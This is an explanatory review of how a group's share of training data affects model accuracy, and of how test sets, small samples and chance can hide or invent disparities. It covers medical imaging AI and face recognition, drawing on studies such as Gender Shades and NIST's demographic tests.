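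The authors also prove a theorem about two models that use the same fixed representation and differ only in their final step, because their developers fine-tuned them on data with different group shares. The theorem uses total variation distance to measure the separation between groups, which is 0 if two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the distance between the groups is at most ε among people with the same correct answer, any group's accuracy can differ between the two models by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by half a percentage point, no group's accuracy can differ by more than 4.5 points.

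The theorem guarantees that a group's share hardly matters when the distance is small, but it doesn't prove that the share matters when the distance is large. At an ε of 0.5, the limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The distance is also hard to measure. In the small set of skin images, even random splits appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, so the theorem provided little information about any group there. The researchers also measured the distance separately for each number in the representation and then averaged the results, which misses differences that appear only in combinations of numbers. Their measurements therefore don't strictly satisfy the theorem's condition.

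The experiments are better evidence for the hypothesis than the theorem is. In all three real-world datasets, groups with more separate representations were more sensitive to their share of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlations between separation and sensitivity were between 0.33 and 0.93. They also tested two large models that other teams had trained on more than a million images. Separation was greatest between types of X-ray, so balancing those should help most if the hypothesis is right. Balancing X-ray types raised accuracy by about two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

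To test for cause and effect, the researchers trained a chest X-ray model to bring the groups' representations closer together. The measured distance fell by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to zero. This result is encouraging but weak, because overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, and the original slope was so small that there was little sensitivity to remove. The loss of overall accuracy also means the method would be a poor way to help any group.

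### Why studies of balancing disagree

Other researchers have reached stronger conclusions in both directions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how far they changed a group's share, how they defined a group and how much data they had.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, conclude that the harm from under-representation is often overstated. They made eight comparisons using seven datasets. In each, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, kept its members in the test data, and measured the gap between the groups' false negative rates. Removing all women from census data on income widened the gap from 8 to 21 percentage points, and removing all women's images from a set of chest X-rays widened it from 1 to 6. Removing all unmarried people from the census data narrowed the gap from 36 points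 to 29. The other five gaps changed by no more than five points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the census gap as much as removing every woman did. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, the team's longer paper, warns against using these results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. It recommends that developers with little data from a disadvantaged group save that data for testing, where it may be more useful.

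These experiments show the effect of removing a small group from the training data, which is different from the effect of increasing its share. People with dark skin supplied only 14% of the images in the team's skin dataset. Removing those images raised the gap from 9 points to 11, but that doesn't show what would have happened if their share had risen to 50%. In the clinic with one cutoff, removing group B moves the cutoff from 51 to 50 and raises B's loss from 81 to 100, whereas giving B an equal share lowers its loss from 81 to 25. A small group may already have little influence on the result, so removing it can have a small effect even when balancing the data would help it a lot.

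In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy for whichever group fared worst on each of four standard tests. It averaged 73.5% with ordinary training. Cutting every group in the training data down to the size of the smallest raised it to 78.8%, close to the 80.5% from a method that directly targets the worst-served group.

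But the groups in these tests were defined by the correct answer as well as by a characteristic such as sex. In one test, the model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the four groups were blond women, blond men, other women and other men. About 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men, so a model could do well on average by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair, but it would then be less accurate for blond men. Making the four groups equal in size removes this misleading link between sex and hair colour.

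The smallest group had 1,387 photographs, so equalising the four groups left only 5,548 of the original 162,770. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 79.7% to 85.6%, although the model saw no additional blond men and 97% of the photographs had been removed. The improvement therefore came from breaking the link between sex and hair colour. Balancing men and women without regard to hair colour would have left that link in place. The choice of what to balance matters. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded data to equalise only the number of examples with each correct answer, average accuracy for the worst-served groups fell to 69.6%.

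A group's share of the training data can affect accuracy for one characteristic and not for another, even within one set of images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models on skin images with seven different ratios of men to women and three mixtures of ages. Models trained mostly or only on men did clearly better on men. The gap closed when the data was balanced and stayed closed even when 95% of the patients were women. Models did better on women than on men only when the training data had no men.

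Among age groups, however, patients aged 50 or under got the best results from every mixture, even when they supplied 5% of the images and patients over 80 supplied 35%. The researchers suggest that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to recognise on older skin. In the scaling law's terms, older patients may have a higher error floor, which a larger share of the data wouldn't lower.

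An earlier study of a commercial skin cancer program found no significant difference between the sexes, although its training data contained more men. Raumanns and colleagues think the amount of data may explain why their own results differed, since that program was trained on more than 150,000 images and their models on only a few thousand. In the larger set, even the smaller group may supply enough examples. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* modestly supports this idea, because its chest X-ray models were slightly more sensitive to a group's share of the data when the fine-tuning set was smaller. However, the two skin studies also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet repeated the sex-ratio experiment with 150,000 images.

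## How can a test set hide a failure?

Someone has to notice that a system works badly for a group before developers can decide whether to collect more data on it. Testing is the usual way to find out, but a test can miss a real disparity if the group's results are averaged with everyone else's, or if the test set includes too few members of the group to measure performance reliably. A test can also show a disparity that is due only to chance.

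### What an average leaves open

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a system correctly identifies, or one minus the false negative rate. Suppose a group supplies a fraction x of the people with the disease in a test set. Overall sensitivity is then a weighted average of the group's sensitivity and everyone else's:

S_overall = x × S_group + (1 − x) × S_others

For a given average, the group's sensitivity is lowest if the system finds every case among everyone else. Setting S_others to 1 and rearranging gives a lower bound:

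S_min = 1 − (1 − S_overall)/x

If the result is negative, the bound is zero.

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, apply this formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program that reads chest X-rays. Across 27 studies, its sensitivity averaged 84%, and women averaged 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47 = 0.66). This is the worst case, not an estimate, and would require the program to detect disease in every sick man. If its sensitivity were 90% for men, it would be 77% for women.

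The calculation is flawed because it uses women's share of all the patients, 47%, as x. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so x should be women's share of those patients. For example, if a test set has 1,000 patients, of whom 470 are women and 100 have the disease, a program with 84% sensitivity misses 16 cases. If 47 of the 100 sick patients are women and all 16 missed cases are among them, the program finds 31 of the 47, or 66%. But if only 30 of the sick patients are women, it could find as few as 14 of the 30, or 47%. The same formula works for accuracy if x is the group's share of all patients, and for specificity (the share of healthy people whom the system correctly clears) if x is the group's share of healthy patients.

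This table gives the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

| Group's share of people with the disease | Overall sensitivity 84% | Overall sensitivity 95% | Overall sensitivity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 66% | 89% | 98% |
| 30% | 47% | 83% | 97% |
| 14% | 0% | 64% | 93% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Walston and colleagues found that Asian patients typically made up about 14% of the patients in datasets that recorded race or ethnicity. If they made up the same share of the sick patients, a program that detected 84% of all sick patients could miss every sick Asian patient. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) gives the milder example of a diagnostic tool that is 92% accurate overall but 74% accurate for one group. By the same reasoning, a gap of that size could occur for any group that makes up less than about 31% of the patients.

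If a group is missing from the test set, the average score doesn't measure how well the system works for that group. Bergman and colleagues imagine a program that reads street signs and is meant for use in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. If the developers test it only on American signs, they can't tell whether it will work in Britain, where signs follow a different standard.

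### What the makers of medical AI disclose

Most companies don't publish results for each group. If they did, nobody would need the lower bound. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the size of each group and the product's results for it, and these covered 52 products. Eight studies gave both for race or ethnicity.

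Newer studies were not clearly more likely to report results by group. The odds rose by an estimated 3.9% per year of publication, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely as others to report such results. One author designed and carried out the review, which increases the risk that it missed or misjudged some studies, but the shortage of results by group is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

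The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it authorises. It had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, including 331 that year, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. Disclosure in the summaries has improved from a very low level. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that 4.5% had demographic information about the people in the tests and 8.7% had an assessment of bias.

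Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, checked all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The summaries gave patients' sex for 43.5% of the devices, their race or ethnicity for 15.5%, and the device's sensitivity for only 32.1%. Readers therefore couldn't calculate the lower bound for most devices, though some of those without a reported sensitivity may do jobs to which it doesn't apply, such as sharpening an image.

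The most recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* by Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), searched the public summaries of cleared devices for evidence on fairness, such as results by group or steps to reduce bias. It found such evidence in 130 of 519 summaries (25%), and the share rose from 12.8% for devices cleared in 2021 to 33.5% for those cleared in 2025. But the 519 exclude another 586 summaries in which the researchers found no relevant evidence on trustworthy AI. Including those lowers the overall share to about 12%. Manufacturers may also have run tests that the summaries leave out.

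*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products had results by make of scanner. One program for detecting lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

### How many people a test needs

A group's results are useful only if the group is large enough. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model that predicts kidney injury. A standard calculation suggests developers need at least 511 patients, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients.

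Tests for disease need even more people, because only those who have the disease count towards sensitivity. Walston and colleagues illustrate this with programs that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way, a test needs about 139 people with tuberculosis. Separate figures for each sex require about 139 of each. In one study 10% of the patients had tuberculosis, so the researchers would have needed about 1,399 patients of each sex, or 2,798 altogether, but they had 1,232. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets in the review were probably too small.

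A large number of patients doesn't help if few of them are ill. Another study had 3,047 patients, but only about six of them (0.2%) had tuberculosis. At that rate, the researchers would have needed more than 85,000 patients of each sex.

Comparing the sexes requires even more people, because both sensitivity estimates are uncertain. With 139 cases of each sex and a true sensitivity of 90% for both, the measured difference could reach seven points by chance. By the usual formula, a study would need about 680 cases of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 85%. At 10% prevalence, that means about 6,800 patients of each sex.

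A test on a very small group will usually miss even a large disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a disparity of 15 percentage points in the data and checked how often a statistical test detected it. The test detected the disparity in about 9% of runs with five people in the group, and in about 95% with 120 people.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equality unless the test had a good chance of detecting a difference. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) handles this well, although it is a company's evaluation of its own product. The system helps decide whether an insurer should approve a treatment in advance, and the company set a tolerance of five percentage points for differences in error rates. It found no significant difference by sex, age,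 socioeconomic status or race. The evaluation included enough people to detect a five-point gap reliably for the first three, but not for race. The paper says that its low statistical power for race reflects the small number of people in some groups "rather than evidence of parity".

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit can also find nothing because it examined the wrong features. They tested a tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity on artificial patient data for which they knew the correct cause. The tool was correct in all 144 cases when it used the right features, but when it used the wrong ones, it failed to identify any of the 48 disparities that came from the model and gave no warning.

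### Disparities that are only chance

Small groups can also make an equal system look unequal. Suppose that ten groups of 100 people take part in a test, and the true error rate is 5% for every group. Each group's measured rate will typically be about two points too high or too low, and the gap between the highest and the lowest will average six to seven points. The results might look like this:

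2%, 3%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7%, 9%

One group appears to have 4.5 times the error rate of another, although the system works equally well for both. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates would average about two percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise disparities across many groups, including the difference and the ratio between the best and worst results. All six overstated the true disparities on average. As a result, a developer may sacrifice accuracy for everyone to remove a disparity that doesn't exist. Also, if developers divide the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups, the language groups will be smaller, so disparities by language will tend to look larger than disparities by age even if the true disparities are the same.

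Lum and colleagues propose a correction based on variance, which measures how far the groups' results are spread around their average. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the variance that comes from chance, so they estimate the second part and subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

For a group of n people with a measured error rate of p percent, the sampling variance is p(100 − p)/n. In the example, the observed variance is 4.4 and the sampling variance averages 4.7, so the corrected variance is slightly negative. Lum and colleagues treat negative values as zero, which is correct here. If the same ten rates had come from groups of 1,000 people, the sampling variance would average only 0.47. The corrected variance would be about 4.0, so the true rates would typically differ from their average by about two points.

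Analysts often estimate the uncertainty in the corrected figure by bootstrapping, in which they draw many random samples from the test results and repeat the calculation on each. This resampling adds random variation to what was already in the test results, so Lum and colleagues use a double correction, which subtracts about twice the sampling variance.

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, when the groups differed, intervals with a single correction contained the true value 60% to 68% of the time, and intervals with a double correction contained it 93% to 95% of the time. When the groups were all equal, single-correction intervals never contained the true value, while double-correction intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

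The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the model identified appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for these disparities included zero, so chance could account for them. The test may still have been too small to detect real disparities, so this result doesn't prove that the model worked equally well for everyone.

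### Very small intersectional groups

Dividing people by two or more characteristics quickly produces tiny groups. The census data covered 48,842 people, but Lum and colleagues found that many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person. Some auditors drop such groups from the analysis, which hides them completely.

The correction for chance also fails when a group has only one member. The group's measured error rate is then either 0% or 100%, and in both cases the formula p(100 − p)/n gives a sampling variance of zero. The correction therefore treats the result as exact, even though it is the least reliable in the dataset.

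A test set can hide a failure if it includes too few members of a group for any result to show a statistically significant disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this minimum group size in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Their main measure is how often people get a favourable decision, such as a loan. If a program refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the result to be significant. Even if the program treated everyone alike, 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. If the group had only 20 members, the program could refuse all of them and the result would still not be significant.

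For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use the observed counts to calculate a range of plausible disparities, starting with almost no assumptions about the rates. The range will be wide for a group of ten people, which shows how little the data can establish. A fixed rule, such as flagging any difference above 20 percentage points, ignores this uncertainty because it applies the same threshold to groups of ten and 10,000.

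*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved if it is too small to test, and publishing its size and raw results with a confidence interval. Developers can then collect more data or merge similar groups. Merging can hide a failure, however, because the lower bound on sensitivity then applies only to the merged group's average. If a small community makes up 10% of the sick people in a merged group, the system could miss everyone in that community and still have 90% sensitivity for the group. When more data isn't available, the paper suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches its decisions.

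### Searching for groups that nobody named

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which groups to compare and to have a record of who belongs to each. Alternatively, a program can search for sets of cases on which the system does badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*.

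The researchers first trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart. For each image, they took the model's score and a numerical description of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose model not built for medicine. They fed both into a clustering program, which sorted similar images into groups. They formed the groups on one set of about 22,000 images and measured the model's performance on another set of the same size. Finally, they searched the patients' records for characteristics that were unusually common in each group.

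The program found 15 groups of images, and the model's accuracy on them ranged from 61% to 92%. For groups based on recorded information, such as sex, age, race and other illnesses, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. In 11 of the 15 groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, even after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

However, the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. The group with 61% accuracy consisted largely of images that the model had scored as showing an enlarged heart. The program sorted images partly by this score, so it could put many of the model's false alarms together, and the model wrongly flagged 98% of the healthy patients in that group. Without that group, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, a spread of 16 points, compared with 14 for the recorded groups.

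In one of the more informative groups, where heavy patients and men were unusually common, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, with a margin of ten points either way. It found 48% among all men and 47% among morbidly obese patients, so an auditor looking at either of those figures would not have noticed the failure. Sorting by score may also account for some of this gap.

Another group with poor results contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, balanced accuracy for patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They could check this on only 200 images because few images were labeled for pacemakers.

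In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) found failures that demographics didn't readily explain. They sorted X-rays into groups by the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image, without using the model's scores. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size with the same proportion of sick patients, sometimes nearly twice as much. The groups generally differed more in how the X-rays were taken and the presence of medical equipment than in patients' sex or ethnicity. An audit by sex, age and race could therefore miss such failures.

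The groups that a program discovers may be hard to understand, or "clinically opaque" in the words of *Beyond Metadata* (2026). Bissoto and colleagues could not explain all of theirs. Two of their groups had similar recorded characteristics, but the model's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points.

People can also misread groups that look easy to describe. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 sets of everyday photographs in which a model had often failed to spot an object. The participants described what they thought was causing the failures, and the researchers tested each description on other photographs that matched it. Participants were right more often when a program designed to find such groups had chosen the sets than when they saw a random selection of the model's mistakes. But a description that fitted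 most of the photographs in a set was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few, and people often described the same set differently. A developer who trusted a wrong description could spend money collecting the wrong data.

Hospitals can make some use of a group even if nobody can explain it. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending any new image that falls into a group with poor results to a specialist. This doesn't protect patients unlike anyone in the original images, because the program can't form a group from people who aren't in those images.

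## How large are the gaps in face recognition?

People use the term "face recognition" for three tasks. Classification sorts a face into a category, such as male or female. A one-to-one check compares a face with one stored photo, as when someone unlocks a phone. A search compares a face with every photo in a database, as when a casino looks for banned gamblers.

A classifier works from a single photo. For checks and searches, a program turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches the threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

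In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, a false negative is usually a nuisance because the owner can try again, but a false positive lets a stranger in. In a search, a false positive can get an innocent person accused, detained or deported, and a false negative helps anyone trying to avoid detection. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) set out these differences in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They complain that critics had often used tests of classification as evidence against recognition.

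Police investigators have often searched with no similarity threshold. The program then returns a fixed number of similar faces, say 50, even if the person they want isn't in the database. The false positive rate of such a search is 100% by design, so the outcome depends on the people who review the list. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the examples of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches.

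### Gender Shades and its re-audit

The best-known figures are for programs that classify a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three of these programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Existing test sets included few darker-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the portraits by sex and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, counting types IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set, or about 270 people.

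Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first test | Darker-skinned women, first test | Darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
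| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7%. With about 270 women in that group, chance could move the rate by about six points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap. IBM's error rate was 12.1% overall, 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, so an auditor who looked at sex and skin type separately would have missed the worst result.

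All three companies in the first test had improved by the time of the re-audit, although IBM's program still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six. The two newly tested companies had error rates close to those the original three had before the publicity. This suggests that naming companies encouraged them to fix the problem, but five companies are too few to prove it. The re-audit also used the same portraits as the first test, so it can't show how much the programs had improved on other photos.

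In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM found evidence that differences in the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks, rather than skin colour itself, may have caused the errors. They altered the skin colour in photos and found that it wasn't causing the gap. They also cropped out the hair and found that hair length wasn't either. A classifier could misread differences in facial structure if it had learned what women look like from a narrow range of faces.

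### NIST's 2019 study of recognition

Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the police photos had race labels. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

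They kept each algorithm's threshold the same for everyone, because a real system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in front of the camera. Many academic studies instead compare groups' false negative rates at equal false positive rates. This effectively gives each group its own threshold and hides any disparity in false positives.

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
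| Typical ratio between groups | 10 to more than 100 | Usually well under 3 |
| Region of birth, in good photos | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people; lowest for Eastern Europeans | Too rare to compare reliably |
| Race, in US police photos | Highest for American Indians; raised for Black and Asian people | Higher for Asian people and American Indians; lowest for Black people |
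| Sex | 2 to 5 times as high for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Higher for children and the elderly | Often higher for younger people |

False negative rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% across algorithms. The more accurate algorithms generally had smaller gaps in false negatives between groups because they made fewer errors. Several algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

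In searches of 1.6 million police photos, Black women had higher rates of false positives than other groups, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to NIST's summary, reproduced in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019). Grother and colleagues could not detect any disparity in false positives for a few of them, including those of Idemia and NEC. A buyer in 2019 could therefore get an accurate search algorithm without a large disparity.

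### Small rates and large ratios

The face recognition industry has stressed how low the error rates are. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes an example from NIST in which the false positive rate was 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men, a tenth of the rate for Black women.

For a one-to-one check, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% is 9 extra false positives per 10,000 attempts by impostors, and most people who try to unlock a phone aren't impostors. But a search makes many comparisons, and each is another chance of a false positive. If one comparison has a false positive rate of f and the database holds N similar people, the chance that a search wrongly flags someone is:

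1 − (1 − f)^N

If the database contains 1,000 people of the same sex and race as the person in the photo, a false match rate of 0.01% per comparison gives about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a rate of 0.1% gives about a 63% chance. An operator would choose a stricter threshold for searches, but the same threshold would still apply to both groups.

Even a very strict threshold produces false alarms if enough people walk past the camera. Grother imagines a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, with a false positive rate of one in a million per comparison. It would wrongly flag about five of them, or nearly 500 if the rate were 100 times as high. Police who scan crowds have the same problem, so British tests of live face recognition, including a trial in Essex, have looked for differences between groups.

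The size of a ratio depends on which groups one compares. For an algorithm from March 2023, Grother reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The second rate, 1.4%, is about 220 times the first and is high even for a one-to-one check. These are extremes from a table with many combinations of country, sex and age, and a ratio between extremes can be enormous simply because one group has almost no errors. NIST therefore also publishes measures that take every group into account, such as the highest rate divided by the geometric mean of all the rates.

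### Where leading algorithms stand

Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2019. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with more recent or awkward photos. At least one search succeeded with a 2014 photo of his face in full profile. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that more than 350 algorithms were in NIST's one-to-one test by March 2026. An algorithm that ranked 112th on border photos missed 1.08% of true matches at a false positive rate of one in a million.

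NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make errors unevenly across demographic groups. The gaps remain much larger for false positives than for false negatives, and false positives are still more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and very young. Biometric Update's report on the September 2026 one-to-one results, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026), also describes the disparities as persistent.

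The size of the gap varies widely between algorithms. NIST's search test uses a database of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database produce a false alarm. With one algorithm that NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40% of searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, or at most 0.6%.

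IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that NIST's latest search results placed it in the top tier for fairness in false positives. The company is describing its own results, but its claim agrees with the 2019 study, in which Idemia's search algorithm showed no detectable disparity.

Some developers achieve this by adjusting each similarity score based on the other scores from the same search. A face that resembles many people in the database can then need a closer match to trigger an alarm. One-to-one checks can't do this because they compare a face with only one photo.

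False negatives are now rare for adults in good photos, but age still matters. Grother reports how well a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI found people ten years after their first photo. It missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose first photo dated from their early teens. It did best on people aged 30 to 60 in the first photo, and outside the teenage years it missed fewer men than women. Some other companies' algorithms did much better on the same test.

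### Why women's results differ

NIST tests finished algorithms and doesn't train its own, so its results can't show directly what causes the gaps. Other researchers have tested several explanations.

In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer tested whether the gap between men and women arises because women are scarce in the training data. They trained a network 42 times, once for each combination of two photo collections, three training methods and seven ratios of men to women, and tested each version on three other datasets. Balancing the training data didn't make the network equally accurate for men and women. The gap was smallest when the training data contained more men than women, and the versions with the smallest gap weren't the most accurate for either sex.

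Hairstyles explain much of women's higher false negative rate, at least in the datasets that Albiero and Bowyer examined in *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are* (2020). Women's hair more often covered part of the face, which left the program less to compare. When the researchers selected photos in which the same amount of face was visible for both sexes, women had the lower false negative rate.

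This doesn't explain women's higher false positive rate. The same study found that photos of two different women tend to be more alike than photos of two different men, which would make women harder to tell apart. The title attributes this to biology, but the study measured similarity between images, so make-up could also contribute.

### Why results differ by race and skin tone

The evidence that training data matters is stronger for false positives by race. Chinese algorithms have low false positive rates for East Asian faces, as one would expect if developers trained them mainly on local faces. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause, and notes that false positives vary between groups even in excellent photos. The Chinese results are indirect evidence, because NIST didn't examine the training data and the algorithms differ in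 other ways.

Training on equal numbers of faces from each race doesn't necessarily minimize gaps in accuracy. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Networks trained only on African faces had smaller gaps in accuracy between the four groups than networks trained on equal numbers of each. This fits the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, in which some groups need more examples than others. However, the study measured overall accuracy on pairs of photos, which combines false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't show how much a better mixture would reduce the gap in false positives.

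Lighting can add to false positives. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Haiyu Wu and colleagues found that Black people's faces were much darker than white people's in photos taken under controlled conditions. Two photos of different people were more likely to match falsely if both were underexposed or both overexposed, because such images contain less detail. Adjusting the light for each person should therefore reduce false positives, but it can't remove the disparities NIST finds in well-exposed portraits.

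Photography has a larger role in false negatives. In NIST's 2019 study, Black people had the lowest false negative rate in police photos, which US agencies take to a standard designed to work for all races. In the poorer photos from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had the highest rates. The two groups aren't the same people, and Grother and colleagues note that differences in the time between photos could explain some of the police results. But a program that was bad at recognising dark-skinned people in general should have done badly on both sets of photos.

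In a US government test, Cynthia Cook and colleagues (2019) had 363 volunteers use eleven commercial systems for taking face photos, then compared all the photos with the same recognition algorithm (*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*). People with darker skin generally got lower similarity scores when the algorithm compared two photos of them, which makes a false negative more likely. The size of this effect varied between systems, and it was almost negligible for the most accurate one. Since the volunteers and the algorithm were the same throughout, this variation must have come from how the systems took the photos.

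Height, like skin tone, can affect how well a camera photographs someone. NIST adds that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle, which also raises false negatives. More training photos might reduce these errors, but moving the camera is simpler.

### How the comparison set changes the gap

A test's results also depend on which people are paired. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairs of people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as random pairs. A developer who tests only random pairs will greatly underestimate how often the program confuses people who look alike. NIST's one-to-one test compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

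In a search, the make-up of the database has a similar effect. NIST (2022) gives a formula that works when false positives are rare and the program makes each comparison separately:

false alarm rate for group i ≈ f_i1 × n_1 + f_i2 × n_2 + …

Here n_1 is the number of people from group 1 in the database, and f_i1 is the rate at which the program falsely matches members of group i to members of group 1. In one of NIST's examples, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false positive rate per comparison is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between women and men. If an operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who aren't in the database, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will trigger a false alarm. Women account for nearly all the false alarms even though they are a minority in the database, and the disparity would be larger if the database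 held equal numbers of women and men.

The formula helps separate the two causes of the 200-fold disparity in NIST's search test. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances to find a false match within her own group. Dividing 200 by 3.4 leaves a roughly 60-fold disparity per comparison, which comes from the algorithm.

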